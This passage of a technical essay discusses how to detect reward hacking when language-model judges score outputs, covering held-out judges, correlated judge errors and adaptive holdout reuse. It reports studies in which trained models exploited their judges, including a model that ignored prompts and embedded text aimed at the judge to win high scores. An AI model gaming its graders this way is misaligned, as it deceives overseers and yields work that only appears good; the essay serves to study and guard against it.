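Changing only the model lowers the mean by 1.2, changing only the prompt lowers it by 0.5, and changing both lowers it by 1.5. The separate effects add up to 1.7 rather than 1.5 because some errors occur only with both the original model and the original prompt. Changing either one removes those errors, so the sum counts them twice.

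The new prompt here is the same question in different words. A new rubric can include criteria missing from the original, such as whether a story drags. A drop in the score may then mean that the search judge correctly applied an incomplete rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied these two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four runs, using either medical or science questions and either a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The reference was a panel of three models from different families: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

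First they held out only the model. The panel applied the same rubrics as the training judge to the same answers, from 300 test prompts in each subject. At each checkpoint, 25 training iterations apart, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge accepted now but hadn't accepted at the previous checkpoint. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel models reject:

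exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly accepted criteria.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously found that almost two thirds of the newly credited criteria had not been met. The weak judge typically erred by accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or by crediting a claim that the answer never stated. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar increase when trained on the medical questions with the weak judge.

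Scoring noise can also raise this rate, because a criterion that a noisy judge accepts by accident counts as newly accepted. Once real improvement slows, these accidents make up a larger share of the newly accepted criteria. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the result, though, because the model trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, which used a different grader and physicians' rubrics. Its score peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, a loss of about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

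GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B when used as the training judge, a difference that an ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted. On about 3,200 expert labels per subject, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5 on a 100-point agreement measure, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on the same test, so they are also far from perfect as a reference.

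Next, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of three models judge with and without the rubric. The panel compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions under the strong judge. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

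One likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. The answers nearly tripled in length during training. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

The judges without a rubric still had a prompt that listed five aspects of quality, with instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Unless that prompt describes the intended quality better than the rubric does, these judges' verdict is not evidence that the rubric left out anything important.

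In *Rubric Dropout*, both judges used test rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics, so the gap between their scores measures the effect of changing the judge model. The fall in the held-out score is a broader test, because training used neither the held-out model nor its rubric.

### From training runs to archives

Both studies changed the weights of the model that wrote the answers, whereas many archive searches leave the generator unchanged and only select among its outputs. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, shows that selection alone can be enough. In each of 12 rounds, a model wrote eight Python programs, and the two highest-scoring programs became examples for the next round. Half the score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate tests, hidden from the search, checked whether the programs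 were correct.

One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. They also merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and the judge gave this behaviour as a reason for a perfect score. A second task produced 37 and 41 such programs, but the search ended with correct ones. Two easier tasks showed no gap. This is a small study by one researcher, so it shows that selection can exploit a judge but not how often it will.

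On the interval task, the gap opened in the first round and never closed, so a chart of the change since that round would have shown almost nothing. Ignoring the size of the gap, as Yang and colleagues do, can therefore miss an error that is present from the beginning. Calibrating the judges on outside material can still reveal it.

Gozel's results are also relevant to choosing a held-out judge. Only 4 of 96 programs fooled a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, on the interval task. When Gozel asked the judges to solve that task themselves, the smaller one succeeded in all three attempts and the larger one in only one of three. Designers can run the same quick test before choosing a judge for tasks with checkable answers, but not for stories, which have no answer key.

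The two-judge procedure and the argument about constant biases apply to archives as well as to training, but the timing does not. Training changes the model, so it can spread a shortcut to every prompt at once. In an archive with a fixed generator, an exploit spreads more gradually, as new stories imitate old ones. The peak at step 240 therefore can't be used to estimate how many generations an archive search can safely run.

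Elites also need re-scoring because the search selected them for their scores, which may be high partly by luck. Yang and colleagues scored new answers that nobody had selected for their scores, so they could compute the gap without this step.

A full archive has an advantage over a training run because its quality can fall only when a worse story replaces a better one. If the designers save the replaced stories, they can adapt the exploitation rate by having the held-out judge compare each new elite with the one it replaced. Suppose the search made 50 replacements between two checkpoints and the held-out judge prefers the old story in 30 of them. The search judge was then wrong 60% of the time by the held-out judge's standard, and the designers have 30 pairs of stories to read. They would expect a rate near 50% if the search judge's choices were unrelated to the held-out judge's preferences.

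Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They take answers written with the rubric in view and measure how much probability the trained model assigns to them once the rubric is removed from its prompt. This measure closely tracked the panel's scores during training, but it would stay constant with a fixed generator because it depends on changes in the model's weights.

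A brief look through the literature of 2025 and 2026 turned up no archive search that reports scores from a held-out judge, although a fuller one might. Some related systems use other checks:

- *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) describes an archive search that re-evaluates 10% of its elites in each generation. This deals with scoring noise.
- *JET* (2026), an evolutionary search over programs for AI agents, reports how well its judge predicts rewards on data held out from the judge's development. This measures the judge's accuracy against known results.
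- Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, recommends testing the winners on held-out data after the experiment. This suits programs, which can run on new inputs, better than finished stories.

*QD-Rec*, the archive search for recommendations, shows why a held-out judge would be useful. Its judge comes from a different model family than its generators, so that it doesn't favour text from its own family. But the same judge both guides the search and gives the final quality scores. In most settings with this judge, the full method scored higher than its two simpler variants, for example 2.91 against 2.51 and 2.40 when choosing companies for Disney to buy.

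In the book-recommendation task, quality was the reader's own star rating, and the three methods finished within 0.07 stars of one another in every setting. The written reason for a recommendation can change a language model's score but not a rating the reader has already given. The method's advantage elsewhere may come from better recommendations or from reasons that appeal to that judge. Scoring the final archives with a held-out judge would help tell which.

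## When the held-out judge makes the same mistakes

In the invented story archive, the held-out judge's mean of 6.9 is 0.8 points above the human raters' 6.1. Both judges make this part of the error, so it doesn't appear in the gap between them. Write the search judge's fresh score for a story as q + c + u and the held-out judge's as q + c + w, where w is the held-out judge's own repeatable error. The gap for that story is

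(q + c + u) − (q + c + w) = u − w.

The gap between the two judges' scores cancels out the stories' quality, so it can isolate error, but it also cancels out c, the error the judges share. If some property of the stories raised both judges' scores by 3.4 points without making the stories better, both curves would climb from 5.0 to 8.4 and the gap would stay at zero. The chart would look the same if the stories had improved by 3.4 points.

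How much a held-out judge misses depends on how closely its errors follow the search judge's. Let δ be the repeatable error that the search has added to the search judge's mean score, and ρ the correlation between the two judges' errors from story to story. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, equally spread and unrelated to quality, and the search selects only on the search judge's scores. Then the held-out judge's mean error rises by ρδ, and

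growth of the gap = (1 − ρ) × δ.

In the story archive, δ is 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 and the gap grew by 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. At a correlation of 0.8, the same 2.3 points of error would have widened the gap by less than 0.5. Averaging several held-out judges that each have a correlation of 0.35 with the search judge only improves precision, because the average still contains the 0.8 points of shared error.

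### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no number of judges can settle the matter by their scores. In their model, judge j's score is q + bⱼ + eⱼ, with bⱼ for the prompt offset and eⱼ for the error on this story. Now take any function h of the story that averages zero over the candidates. Suppose that the true quality is q + h instead of q, and that every judge's error is eⱼ − h instead of eⱼ. The score is then

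(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

exactly as before. (The zero average only stops a constant from moving between the offset and the error.)

Suppose five judges all give one story an 8 and another a 6. The first story may be two points better. Or both may deserve a 7, and every judge adds a point to the first for its long, polished sentences and takes a point from the second for being plain. The scores are the same in both cases, so the designers can't distinguish them by computing averages, correlations or measures of disagreement from those scores. They need outside evidence, such as human ratings or a test of correctness, or an assumption about how the judges err.

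### What disagreement measures

It is tempting to treat disagreement between judges as a sign that their errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab work out what it does measure. If each judge's error is a shared part c plus an independent part uⱼ, a panel of J judges has

variance of the panel's mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around the panel's mean. The shared part is missing from the second formula. With both variances at 0.25, going from two judges to ten raises the expected disagreement from 0.125 to 0.225, while the variance of the panel's error falls from 0.375 to 0.275 and can never go below 0.25.

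In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries, then had two judges not used in training rate the answers the search produced. They report that the judges disagreed on 11.9–12.1% of items across eight runs, and infer from this that the two score independently.

But they define that figure as the standard deviation of the two judges' scores for a question, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the questions, not as a share of items. For two scores a and b, the standard deviation is |a − b|/2. In the first run one judge averaged 0.637 and the other 0.850, so the measure would be at least 0.106 even if the second judge always scored a constant amount above the first. Most of the reported 0.120 therefore comes from the second judge's higher average. Two judges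 with the same blind spots would disagree just as steadily if one scored more leniently than the other.

The questions in that experiment have reference answers, so the claim could be tested directly by marking each judge's errors against the references and correlating them. The main result doesn't depend on the claim, though, because no language model judged it. The share of questions for which the search found an answer in its top three documents rose from 71.9% without rewriting to as much as 74.0%.

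### How many judges a panel is worth

When reference answers are available, the error correlation gives a panel's effective size. If J judges have errors with equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, their mean error has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

For independent judges it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as precise as the panel:

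J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine models from seven families. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the judges had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

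9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.18

independent ones, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. The first five judges already supply about 1.96 of these. As J grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. On two other sets of language-reasoning questions the effective number was 2.35 and 2.48.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if errors were independent. So if nine held-out judges all prefer the final archive to the initial one, that is much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions.

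The correlation of 0.391 may be somewhat too high because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. When 52 people choose one label and 48 choose another, the majority label isn't clearly correct, but nine judges that choose the minority label are all counted as making the same error.

### Bringing in an outside measure

This problem arises with any imperfect standard. Afrin and Shihab call an outside measure of quality an anchor and write it as q + η, where q is the true quality and η is the anchor's error. Ignoring the offset, subtracting the anchor from judge j's score gives eⱼ − η, where eⱼ is the judge's own error. The same η enters every judge's apparent error, so the anchor's noise looks exactly like a mistake that all the judges share.

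Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 0.5, half of it shared, so the true correlation between judges' errors is 0.5. Measuring the errors against the scores of one human rater with a noise variance of 0.5 adds 0.5 to every variance and every covariance. The apparent correlation becomes 0.75/1.0 = 0.75, and the designers would reject judges whose errors are less correlated than they appear.

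A second anchor can remove this distortion. Measure judge j against the first anchor and judge k against the second, and take the covariance:

Cov(eⱼ − η₁, eₖ − η₂) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ) − Cov(eⱼ, η₂) − Cov(η₁, eₖ) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the last three terms are zero and only the true covariance remains. In the example, using two raters brings the estimate back to 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

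The independence condition is hard to meet. If both raters share a taste that the judges lack, the last term is positive and the judges look more similar than they are. If the raters and judges all overrate polished prose to the same degree, that error cancels in both differences and the estimate excludes it. Using two anchors corrects for independent noise, but the identification limit still applies to any error the judges and anchors share.

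Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact test of correctness and a held-out judge. They confirmed the correction only on simulated data. On real data, they compared two learned judges from different model families as possible anchors. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each score were quality plus independent error, the covariance of the scores would equal the variance of quality, which can't be negative. At least one judge was therefore not a usable anchor on open-ended prompts. Stories are open-ended too, so human raters are the more plausible anchor for them.

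### A training run that also fooled its held-out judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a shared error can mislead. Its gold-standard judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 answers to general prompts from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used these scores to fine-tune smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. The others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. They were trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning and then trained further with reinforcement learning.

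Next, the smaller judges supplied the rewards for training three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the training judge and the gold-standard judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. This is the two-judge procedure from the previous section, with GPT-OSS-120B as the held-out judge.

Before training, the judges differed little. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha measured on 738 examples, where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge and 0 is chance.

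| Training judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Gold-standard scores during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Similar exploitation |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |
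| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Similar exploitation |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Similar exploitation |

Every training judge ended up giving close to the highest scores to the models trained against it. With non-reasoning judges, the gold-standard judge's scores for those models eventually fell, so a held-out judge would have revealed the problem. Using larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges that had imitated the gold-standard judge, the gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, with no drop to indicate a problem.

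Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found the same strategy in all of them. The answers didn't do what the prompt asked, but they included text aimed at the judge that led it to rate them highly. The gold-standard judge still rated such answers highly after the researchers rewrote its prompt to target the pattern.

A different judge, GPT-4.1, did no better on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where it compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Although the prompts, judge and scoring format all differed from those in training, the same Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A version trained on pairwise comparisons scored 90.8% and 86.2% respectively, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3. The other two base models did not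 reach this level on the benchmark, so success with the training judge did not guarantee success with GPT-4.1.

The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges in the table differed by less than a point in their agreement with the gold-standard judge, but only one of them was used to train models that fooled the gold-standard judge. Imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning probably also passed on its weaknesses. Measuring agreement on ordinary answers couldn't detect this, because ordinary answers don't contain the text that exploits those weaknesses.

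An archive search with a fixed generator would probably find such a strategy less easily, since the Llama model learned it through hundreds of updates to its weights. But if one candidate used it, the search would keep that candidate and generate others like it. Both judges' means would then rise together as the strategy spread across cells. A sudden joint rise late in a run is therefore a reason to read the newest elites.

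### Images that fooled a second network

An archive search produced an early case of shared error, years before language-model judges. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes a MAP-Elites search for pictures that an image-recognition network would classify with high confidence, with one cell for each class of object. The search produced images that the network classified with high confidence but that people can't recognise as anything.

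The researchers then tried a held-out judge. They evolved images against one network and showed them to a second, which had the same architecture and training and differed only in its random starting weights. They did this with networks for handwritten digits and for everyday objects. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reports that images that fooled one network generalised to others.

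The second network was extremely similar to the first, so the experiment provides little evidence about a judge with different training. It does rule out the weakest form of holding out, which is to retrain the same judge from a new random start. The search never used the retrained judge, but that judge may still make many of the original's errors.

### Is a different provider enough?

A common precaution is to take the held-out judge from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes, using the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random guessing would give 13% and 33%.

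Sharing a company raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and by 2.2 on the second. Accuracy also raised it: for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression coefficients add up to 5.0 points on the first leaderboard and 13.5 on the second. On the second leaderboard, choosing two such models therefore reduces independence about six times as much as choosing two from the same company.

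Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models in the role of judge, choosing the better of two answers. They found almost no benefit from changing provider among leading models:

| Pair of judges | Mean error correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| Two leading models from different providers | 0.42 |
| A leading model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 |

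Even sharing an underlying model had no consistent effect on how correlated two judges' errors were. The main panel combined five small models with two prompts each. Pairs of judges built on the same model had error correlations 0.08 lower than other pairs on one dataset and 0.19 higher on another.

The two studies therefore disagree about the effect of sharing a provider, which may be partly because they compared different sets of models. A public leaderboard contains many close relatives, such as several versions of one base model, which make a company's models look alike. Hossain and colleagues compared only six leading models. The measures also differ, since Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Both studies find that strong models tend to fail on the same items, even when they come from different companies.

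Mixing strong and weak judges may help less than it appears to. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the low error correlation between small and leading models, 0.07, can mean that the small models are right where the leading ones are wrong, or just that they are often wrong. Wrong labels in the test set could produce a similar pattern. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and on the rest two leading models err independently 5% of the time. Both would be marked wrong on most of the mislabelled items, which alone gives them an error correlation of about 0.33. A small model that errs 34% of the time would have a correlation of only about 0.07 with either of them, because its many other errors dilute the shared ones. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of randomly flipped labels and found it slight, but they tested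 it only on the small models.

Changing the kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All the judges applied the same criteria to material that people had already rated, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. When the decision model Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models also made the same errors.

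The judges may share these errors partly because of how their instructions were worded. On the graded criteria, all the judges used one version of the instructions and the human raters used another. On six of seven sets of material, Jev and every language model gave lower ratings on average than people did. The Decider is also a fine-tuned language model, so it differs less from the other judges than it seems to. For the story archive, the result supports changing the held-out judge's rubric as well as its model, because two different models given the same flawed question can make the same mistake.

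### Held-out judges that age

The correlation between two judges' errors can also change during a run. Developers often fine-tune a judge on responses from the models available at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such judges evaluate responses from later models. They trained judges on pairs of solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, written by older models that solved about 25% of the problems, and then tested them on pairs from newer models that solved about 45%.

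The judges' accuracy fell for all three base models under all three training methods. Retraining the judges on solutions from the newer models improved their accuracy on the same test by up to 7.6 percentage points, so at least part of the loss came from outdated training examples. Newer models may also make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to spot. In nearly every case, the judges also did worse on problems they hadn't seen in training.

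An archive's stories also change during a search, so a held-out judge can become outdated and mislead in either direction. If it was fine-tuned on ordinary stories and can't tell good from excellent, its scores will level off while the stories are still improving, and the gap between the two judges will grow without any exploitation. If it starts to reward the same surface features as the search judge, the gap will shrink while exploitation continues. Singh and colleagues studied only mathematics and only fine-tuned judges, so the size of the effect is unknown for a general model prompted to judge stories.

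### Choosing a judge by its errors

Since neither a different provider nor a different design guarantees different errors, designers should measure them. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for estimating how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. For a held-out judge, the quantity to estimate is the fraction of the search judge's error that it would reproduce. When the two judges' errors have different spreads σ_S and σ_H, the ρ in the formula for the gap becomes

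fraction missed = ρ × σ_H / σ_S = Cov(e_S, e_H) / Var(e_S).

This can rank candidates differently from the correlation alone, as three invented ones show:

| Candidate | Error correlation with the search judge | Spread of its errors relative to the search judge's | Fraction of the error missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

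Candidate B has the lowest correlation only because it makes many errors of its own, and it would miss slightly more of the exploitation than A. Once the designers have matched the spread of its scores to the search judge's, its scores also respond less to quality, so real improvement would also open a gap between the two judges' scores.

For the story archive, the measurement could go as follows:

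1. Run a short pilot search and collect perhaps 200 stories, some ordinary and some that the search judge scored very highly. Ordinary stories alone may contain none of the properties that a search exploits.
2. Have two separate groups of people rate every story, without seeing any judge's score.
3. Score the stories with the search judge and each candidate, averaging repeated scores if a judge is noisy, and put everything on the common scale.
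4. Subtract the first group's mean rating from the search judge's score and the second group's from the candidate's. The covariance of these differences across stories estimates Cov(e_S, e_H), by the two-anchor correction.
5. Estimate Var(e_S) the same way, as the covariance between the search judge's score minus the first group's rating and its score minus the second group's.

Among the candidate judges whose scores follow the human ratings well, the best is the one that misses the smallest fraction. The estimate will be rough because, with 200 stories, a correlation near 0.35 has a standard error of at least 0.06. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.35 from 0.60, but not from 0.30. People can also make the same mistakes as the judges, which would make the estimated fraction too low.

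A pilot also can't include an exploit that the search discovers only at generation 80. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the steep rise came after 700 steps at the earliest, so a correlation measured on answers from step 100 would not have revealed it. If designers add a few dozen newly rated elites to the trusted set at later checkpoints, they can check whether the held-out judge still makes different mistakes from the search judge, and replace it if it doesn't.

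## How a held-out judge stops being independent of the search

A held-out judge can lose its independence without making any new mistakes. Its scores don't enter the replacement rule, but designers read them and act on them, and those actions can steer the search. This happens in four main ways:

- The designers stop the search when the held-out mean peaks. In the invented story archive, that means keeping the archive from generation 75, where the mean is 7.1.
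- They run the search many times, perhaps with different settings, and keep the run with the highest held-out mean.
- They read the stories on which the two judges disagree and rewrite the search judge's prompt to reduce the disagreement.
- After an alarm, they add the held-out judge to the search, so that both judges' scores decide which stories enter the archive.

### What these decisions cost

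Suppose that 20 runs are equally good and that each run's held-out mean has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the 20 means will be too high by 1.87 standard errors on average, or about 0.19, according to the expected-maximum formula used earlier for lucky scores. Picking the run with that mean therefore makes exploitation look milder, since a true gap of 1.5 would appear as about 1.31.

Scoring the winner again with the same held-out judge may not help. If that judge's repeatable errors have a standard deviation of 0.45 across stories, their average over 20 stories has a standard deviation of 0.45/√20, or about 0.1, across runs. Picking the highest-scoring run then partly selects for stories this judge overrates, and it will overrate them again when it rescores them.

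Stopping at a peak usually inflates the held-out score less. If the archives at generations 50, 75 and 100 are equally good, keeping the best-scoring of the three adds about 0.08 to the score, and less if they share many elites.

Rewriting the search judge's prompt to remove its disagreements with the held-out judge can do more damage, because some of those disagreements are the held-out judge's mistakes, and removing them copies its errors into the search. Suppose the rewriting raises the correlation between the two judges' errors from 0.35 to 0.6, while the search still adds 2.3 points of error. The gap between the judges' scores then grows by 0.9 points instead of 1.5, although the stories are no better. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained to imitate their gold-standard judge are an extreme case of this copying.

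The earlier model of 100 candidates for one cell shows what happens when the search also uses the held-out judge. In this version, scoring has no noise, and the held-out judge has its own error with the same standard deviation of 0.5.

| Average for the winning story | Search judge decides | Mean of both judges decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality above the mean | 2.05 | 2.14 |
| Search judge's error | 1.02 | 0.80 |
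| Held-out judge's error | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Gap between the judges | 0.51 | 0 |

Adding the second judge to the search can be sensible because it improves the search. But the gap between the judges then disappears even though both still overrate the winner by 0.80, so designers who want to keep measuring exploitation need a new held-out judge.

### When each question depends on the last answer

Statisticians know this problem from test sets, the examples researchers set aside to check a model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) mentions tuning, stopping rules and analysts' decisions among the ways people reuse test sets.

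Reuse does limited harm if the questions are fixed in advance. For k classifiers chosen before anyone sees a result, the chance that any measured error rate on n examples is more than ε from the truth is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). A list ten times as long needs only slightly more examples. The bound fails when the answers to earlier questions shape the later ones, as an attack described by Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, shows:

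1. Submit k lists of random guesses at n hidden yes-or-no labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each label, take the majority vote of the lists that remain.

Each surviving list is slightly better than chance on this test set by luck, and the vote combines these small gains. With 400 lists and 4,000 labels, a normal approximation gives the combined list an apparent accuracy of about 57%, compared with about 52% for the best single list. On any other labels it would score 50%. The false gain is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of lists and n is the number of labels.

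Dwork and colleagues also provide a way to compare leaks. If everything an analyst has learned from the test set fits into b bits, the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵇ times what it would be for a plan fixed in advance. With such a plan, a normally distributed held-out mean is off by more than three standard errors 0.27% of the time. Choosing among 20 runs raises the limit to 5.4%, or to 27% if each run has five checkpoints. Nine yes-or-no answers raise it above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. A designer who reads the scores of individual stories before rewriting a prompt learns far more than nine bits.

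This theory fits a large archive in which the held-out judge scores the same random sample of cells at every checkpoint. The sampled cells are the test set, and the designers' decisions may come to suit them better than the rest of the archive. The theory applies equally to a fixed set of calibration stories or human ratings.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, lets an analyst check results against a holdout set while learning little about the set. For each check, the analyst supplies a function that gives every example a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a classifier labels the example correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

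1. Choose a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. Add random noise to T.
2. For each question, compute the mean on the training set and the mean on the holdout set.
3. Add fresh noise to the threshold for this comparison. If the two means differ by no more than that, return the training mean. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout mean with noise added, reduce B by one and draw new noise for T.
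5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

In the story archive, the search judge's mean can replace the training mean. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 points and we ignore the noise. At generations 0 and 25, the designers would learn only that the judges agree. At generations 50, 75 and 100, they would get the held-out means, which would use three units of budget.

Every answer before the budget runs out is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen tolerance of the true population mean. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, because agreement reveals so little, but the number of alarms must grow more slowly than the square of that size.

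In a test with random labels, where no classifier can really beat 50% accuracy, an analyst selected 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables by checking them against an ordinary holdout set of 10,000 examples. The resulting classifier seemed to be over 63% accurate on that same set, an error that Thresholdout prevented.

The proof itself requires much more data, about 14 million examples for 100 questions, ten alarms, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's constants for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones. A search with an archive of 20 stories can still use the idea of hiding small differences, but the guarantee won't apply.

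### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, which only need to show the best result so far:

1. Measure the new submission's loss (its error rate, for example) on the test set.
2. If this beats the previous best by more than a step size η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

If the step size is η, a loss between 0 and 1 can improve by a full step only about 1/η times, so the history of answers can be encoded in few bits. With a suitable step size, the published best loss after k submissions is, with high probability, within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, where n is the number of held-out examples. Another version sets the step size from the data by comparing the new submission with the previous best on each example. It resisted the random-guess attack, and on 1,785 real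 submissions to a photo-quality competition it produced nearly the same rankings as ordinary scoring.

With a step of 0.5, the Ladder would report the story archive's held-out means as 5.0, 6.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.0. Because it never reports a decrease, the designers would still see 7.0 if the held-out mean dropped to 5.5, and they would miss the strongest sign of exploitation. The Ladder is therefore better suited to choosing between runs than to monitoring a single run.

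Later work found further limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Twenty runs, each with its own Ladder, are much like 20 accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting on small samples. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), the penalty for adaptive reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria a benchmark reports. Separate held-out scores for each of 20 cells are similar feedback.

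Both algorithms keep the mean score on a sample close to the mean the same judge would give the whole population, so neither removes an error the judge already has. If the held-out judge overrates polished stories by 0.8 points, the population mean includes that error, and so does a perfect estimate of that mean.

### What happened to real test sets

Reusing a test set has done less harm in practice than the theory allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11–14 on ImageNet, but the models kept almost the same order. Each point gained on the old tests corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If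 later models had only adapted to the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because it shows participants a public score from one part of the test set and reveals a private score from the other part only at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions. They found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy, in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. Most exceptions had very small test sets, or public and private parts that differed systematically. For competitions scored by accuracy, the researchers suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

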